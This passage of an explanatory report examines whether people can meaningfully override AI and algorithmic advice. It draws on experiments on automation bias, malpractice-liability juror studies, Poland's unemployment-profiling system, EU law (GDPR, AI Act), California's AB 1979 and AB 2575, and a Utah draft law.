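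Advice on demand has a different weakness, since the people most likely to over-rely on it may ask for it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who often used generative AI in daily life were no more likely to request it in the experiment, but relied on it much more. Participants without advice wrote less detailed answers but more often included key information the AI had left out. In the film experiments described earlier, a request button did little to preserve people's willingness to say "I don't know".

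### The cost of slowing people down

A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to the day of someone who decides 100 cases. It may also make people less willing to use the system. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than those that showed advice immediately (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5). They also reported slightly less trust in the forcing designs and slightly less desire to use them frequently, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and want to use it less.

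*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate such friction but thinks most people abandon demanding systems in routine work. The forcing experiments did not test this, because they did not measure whether people would keep using each design.

A small loss of users could cancel the benefit of a forcing design. People in the meal experiment were right about the ingredient in 42% of cases without AI, 56% with immediate advice and 57% with a forcing design. Suppose 80% of people used the immediate version but only 70% used the forcing design, and non-users were right 42% of the time. Average accuracy would then be 53.2% with the immediate version and 52.5% with the forcing design. These uptake figures are invented, but a real difference in uptake could have the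 same effect, so an optional system needs to be tested for continued use as well as accuracy. The balance would be different where missing an AI error does much more harm than rejecting correct advice.

User ratings cannot replace either test. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study thought questions about changing a step were more helpful, but questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance more. An organisation could limit annoyance by interrupting people only when a mistake would be serious or the system's advice is uncertain.

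### Requiring a reason for an override

Requiring a reason for each override adds work only when people disagree with the system, which can help if they make too many unnecessary changes. *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) tested three methods with people who could adjust statistical forecasts when they knew a special event would disturb the usual pattern. People used the forecasts better and were more accurate when they had to record a reason for each change, or when the statistical forecast remained the default unless they explicitly asked to change it. Asking them for the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast was less successful.

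The first two methods left people free to use what they knew about special events but made it less convenient to change a forecast on a whim. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which reports the 2007 survey of 149 forecasters mentioned earlier, likewise recommends that companies make managers justify adjustments in writing. It also advises companies to check whether the adjustments improved accuracy.

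In Poland, a similar rule coincided with almost no overrides. In 2014, the government introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could change the result, but they had to type a justification and the system recorded the change, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that clerks overrode just under one result in 100, mainly because they lacked time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

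The override rate was low even though, in an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the system useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks who were critical of the system still hesitated to correct it openly, and that some worked around it instead. Recorded overrides therefore understated how much staff disagreed with the system.

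We cannot tell from the Polish case how much the typed justification alone discouraged overrides, because clerks were also short of time and worried about their supervisors. Kentucky's judges also had to give reasons, but they often overruled the default, and nobody oversaw them. A required reason may therefore discourage overrides mainly when people expect someone to hold it against them.

Recorded reasons can help designers find faults. If many clinicians override a drug warning because the patient has taken the drug safely before, the designers could make the software check for that. But a prescription can be risky even when the recorded reason is good, because a physician may promise to monitor the patient and then forget. In the primary-care study *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians were right to override just over two-thirds of drug interaction warnings, but did what they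 said they would do in less than two-thirds of those cases.

To learn why people override advice without discouraging them from doing so, an organisation could ask for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether the person followed the advice or overrode it. Following the advice would then be no easier than overriding it. Designers could also learn why people accept wrong advice, which they cannot learn from overrides alone. None of the studies above tested this arrangement, and it would still take up staff time.

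## When does a formal right to override work in practice?

A formal right to override works only if people can use it without too much effort or risk. They need the authority to change a decision, enough time and information to judge the advice, the competence to spot errors, and protection from being penalized for disagreeing. European and Californian law covers authority better than time or penalties.

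### Five conditions for a usable override

Any of the five conditions can be missing while the written rule stays the same.

| What people need | How it can be missing |
|---|---|
| Authority | Staff may disagree, but only an absent manager or the supplier can change the result |
| Time | Staff have so many cases that they can do little more than approve them |
| Information | Staff see a score but not the facts behind it, or can't tell that those facts are out of date |
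| Competence | Staff can't recognise wrong advice, or have lost practice at deciding without the system |
| Protection from penalty | Managers question people who override but never people who agree |

Wrong advice is likely to go uncorrected if any of the five conditions fails. If each condition held independently in 80% of cases, all five would hold in about 33%.

An employer can grant staff the authority to override in a written policy, but it is harder to give them the competence to do it well. Most of the bail judges described earlier could override the algorithm for any reason, but did worse than it when they did so. The clerks who used Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people also had formal authority to override it, but they seldom did because they lacked time and feared trouble with supervisors. A low override rate can be a good sign if a system is nearly always right,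 but most Polish job centres wanted this one changed.

A clinician who has time to review a recommendation may still lack the information needed to judge it. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports an example from the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians. A treatment recommendation may seem plausible but be based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check what went into it.

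Nurses describe similar problems. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with Susan, a fictional composite nurse who spends a week looking for someone able to override the AI scheduling system that gave her an unwanted shift. Later she corrects AI-generated summaries and orders, and by the end of the shift she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. Wells and Park built their inventory of tools from focus groups with nurses, a review of industry and news sources, and a workshop. They conclude that employers often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors.

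That conclusion rests partly on a survey by a nurses' union, and Wells and Park wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large AI companies. The report is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. But a nurse who doesn't know who would be held responsible for an error can't judge the risk of overriding a tool or following it.

### What European law requires

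Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

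The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap, because an organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. EU data-protection authorities have therefore advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score. Article 22 can then apply even if the lender is formally free to ignore the score.

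Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stop the system, choose not to use it in a particular situation, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

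These duties cover authority, information and competence fairly directly. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum. Neither article specifically protects an employee whose manager penalises them for overriding, although employment law may. Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard. In the flight-simulator experiments described earlier, students who were taught about it followed fewer wrong instructions but were no better at noticing what the aid had missed.

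The high-risk duties, originally due to start in August 2026, do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

### When disagreeing with AI raises the risk of losing a lawsuit

A physician may have the authority to override advice and still fear the consequences of doing so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) relies mainly on a randomised study that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in a hypothetical malpractice case. The radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain in one version and lung cancer in the other.

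The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five descriptions of the AI's role. The results below, for the 652 people who read the brain-bleed case, come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
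|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% |
| It also missed the bleed | About 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and they learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |
| It found the bleed, and they learned that half its warnings are false alarms | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the share of participants who blamed the radiologist was 16.6 percentage points higher when the AI had caught it than in the version without AI. With roughly 130 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be between about 5 and 28 points. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour.

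Learning about false alarms removed the extra blame. The 48.8% in the last row is slightly below the figure for no AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. A defence lawyer could tell the jury the AI's error rates, if the hospital or supplier has measured them and the court allows it.

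Participants judged only cases in which the AI was right or made the same mistake as the radiologist, so the study can't show how they would treat a radiologist who followed a wrong warning. They also gave individual verdicts based on a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

A modest change in legal risk can turn optional advice into a practical obligation. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with an AI warning that has a 1% chance of being right. If a needless scan does 1 unit of harm and a missed bleed does 50, overriding the warning prevents 0.99 units of harm on average and causes 0.5, so overriding is the better choice.

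The radiologist's own losses are different. A needless scan might take 0.1 units of their time, while a missed bleed might mean a loss of 20 units through legal trouble and a damaged reputation. Overriding saves them about 0.1 units but carries an expected loss of 0.2, so ordering the scan is safer. If most radiologists reason this way, the AI's warning works like an order, although they are all free to ignore it. Bernstein worries about this kind of "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious. The study did not test whether radiologists change their behaviour, but Albright's research on bail suggests that official advice can affect decisions by changing who gets the blame.

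### Does it matter whether the AI recommends standard care?

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about treatment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed by chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the physician had followed or rejected that advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision. The samples included 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, while American courts usually leave the verdict to lay jurors.

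When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated a physician who rejected the advice as less reasonable than one who accepted it. When it recommended a different dose, they rated the two similarly. A physician who rejects advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI and normal practice, so these comparisons don't separate the two effects. The same averages also allow a comparison between physicians who gave the same dose.

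| Who judged | Dose the physician gave | Followed the AI | Overrode the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| 1,202 American adults | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| 1,358 German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| 1,358 German adults | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 (could be chance) |
| 248 German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.24 (could be chance) |
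| 248 German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.76 |

American adults judged disagreement with the AI equally harshly whether or not the physician gave the standard dose, so following normal practice did not fully protect a physician who overrode the AI. The German physicians clearly penalised disagreement only when the dose was nonstandard, so a court that relies on medical experts might be more forgiving of an override that follows the usual guidelines.

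The penalties are small, however, and every average is above the midpoint of 4. Most groups leaned towards thinking that a reasonable physician could have made the decision, even when it went against the AI and harmed the patient. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, but the American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which tested the same scenario on 2,000 adults.

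Malpractice lawsuits over AI are rare. An executive at The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that no documented American malpractice case had centered on AI. She also warned that physicians could be blamed for ignoring AI or for relying on it too much. As of June 2026, the insurer's chief executive had still seen almost no AI-related lawsuits, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). The threat of liability is therefore mostly a prediction, though physicians may act on it before any court confirms it.

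### California's two bills

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a bill that preserves clinicians' independent judgement but vetoed another that would have protected clinicians who used that judgement to override a system. He signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had backed, according to Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. Both of the vetoed bills concerned health care workers.

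AB 1979 became weaker on its way through the California legislature. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April version describes a duty to ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on a decision-support system's output, and that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement when approving a decision based on it. By July, the bill only required health facilities to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise such judgement, according to a later analysis by the board. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* reports that the signed law has the same wording.

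A hospital whose physicians approved every recommendation unread would have broken the rule under the April wording, but it might comply with the final wording if those physicians could have stopped to think. That will depend largely on whether regulators treat an impossible workload as a failure to take reasonable steps. According to a California Legislature digest, the law also bans using AI to independently perform clinical functions reserved for licensed professionals, and licensing boards can go to court to enforce it.

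The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), which was vetoed, would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" the worker's override of a clinical system or reliance on it, according to the version of 18 June. The worker had to be using professional judgement within their scope of practice, and could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner about retaliation. Health facilities would also have had to explain, on request, how a system worked and its known limitations. An earlier draft would have required them to tell workers that they could override the system, but the June amendments removed that duty.

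AB 2575 would also have restricted a legal defence that blames the user for not overriding the system. Suppose a hospital's system recommends the wrong dose, a nurse follows it and the patient sues. The hospital might argue that it isn't liable because the nurse's failure to override broke the causal link between its system and the harm. The bill would have barred this defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system, though they could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault.

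In a letter published by the California Hospital Association, a coalition of hospitals, physicians and health insurers objected that the bill gave workers "unrestrained authority" to override a system without review or supervision. The association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* adds that hospitals could not have acted against a worker even when a patient was harmed. The June text was narrower than both descriptions. Workers still had to meet the normal standard of care, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) noted of a similar April version, and the word "solely" allowed discipline for careless treatment.

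If a nurse dismissed an infection warning, the patient deteriorated and the hospital suspended the nurse, it would often have been hard to tell whether the hospital was punishing the override or poor care. Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide this by ruling on clinical standards beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). That is a reasonable objection to the choice of enforcer, and the legislature could meet it by having a clinical licensing board assess the care. Newsom's veto message did not discuss the bill's provision on blaming workers in court, so his view of it is unknown.

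### Utah's definition of meaningful review

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a draft law on 24 November 2026 that goes further than California's. The draft is meant for the 2027 legislative session, has no bill number yet and could still change. According to Nonalgorithmic, it counts a review as "meaningful" only if a licensed clinician assesses each output with the individual patient in mind before the patient receives it. The clinician must also have the power to alter or reject the output.

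Review would not count if a clinician checked only a sample of outputs, checked them after they had reached patients, or merely confirmed that the system ran or a form was complete. It also would not count if outputs went ahead by default unless a clinician stopped them, or if a heavy workload, time pressure or missing information kept the clinician from judging each output properly.

The last exclusion makes time and information part of the legal definition. A similar rule for Polish clerks would have ruled out much of what they did. A regulator would still have to decide how many outputs are too many. A clinician who reviews 300 in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, which may be enough for a routine prescription renewal but not for a difficult diagnosis. The definition also can't make anyone think carefully, since a physician with plenty of time could still approve everything.

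A system that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. Hospitals would have to record who may act on each tool's output and when a clinician must review or overrule it. They also could not make using a tool a condition of employment, so clinicians would have a legal right to decline a tool as well as to override it. The drawback is that some clinicians would never try a tool that could help their patients.

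The draft's malpractice provisions seem to protect clinicians who follow AI advice more than those who override it. Neither using AI nor declining to use it would by itself breach the standard of care. A clinician who acted on wrong advice would be presumed to have met that standard, unless the system showed something that could reasonably have revealed the error. According to Nonalgorithmic, there is no equivalent presumption for clinicians who consult the AI, disagree with it and turn out to be wrong. The juror experiments suggest that clinicians already face pressure to follow AI advice, and this difference could add to that pressure if it remains in the final law.

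### Can a right to override excuse a bad system?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that the reliance on human oversight is itself the problem. He surveyed 41 policies, including the GDPR, a Canadian rule that people must make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of some uses of facial recognition. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect.

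He argues that such policies can also do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. Suppose a welfare agency faces criticism because its fraud-detection software often accuses innocent people. The agency announces that a caseworker will review every accusation, and the criticism fades. If caseworkers approve almost all the accusations, the software harms nearly as many people as before, but the agency can now blame the caseworker for each mistake.

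A supplier can benefit from the same arrangement. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama case, a family sued over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities after a patient died. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Bettelheim also cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University, who argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume that the operator controls the technology. The AMA wants hospitals, insurers and suppliers to answer for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular AI product.

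One reply to Green is that overrides do catch some errors. Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County investigated many families that the tool alone would have missed because a software fault had made their scores too low. Green's survey included documents on the same tool. The case is compatible with his claim that people can't catch errors reliably, since these workers had unusually good information and experience. But it shows that removing the override can also do harm.

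Another argument for keeping a human decision-maker is that it preserves accountability. A person refused a benefit can ask a named official for reasons and challenge those reasons. This is valuable only if the official could have decided otherwise. An official who has two minutes per case and a supervisor who questions every override can take the blame for decisions they had little control over.

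Green would let governments use algorithms and keep human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the system until it won approval. These replies are good reasons to keep an override, but they don't justify adopting a system that would be too inaccurate without one.

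An agency could gather the evidence Green asks for by planting known errors in a trial, as researchers did in the physician experiments. If staff corrected 30 of 100 planted errors under their normal workload, the agency could expect about 70 of 100 similar errors to get through. Green's test could also delay a system that would do better than the officials who now decide alone, so a fair review would compare the system and its overseers with current practice rather than with perfect decisions.
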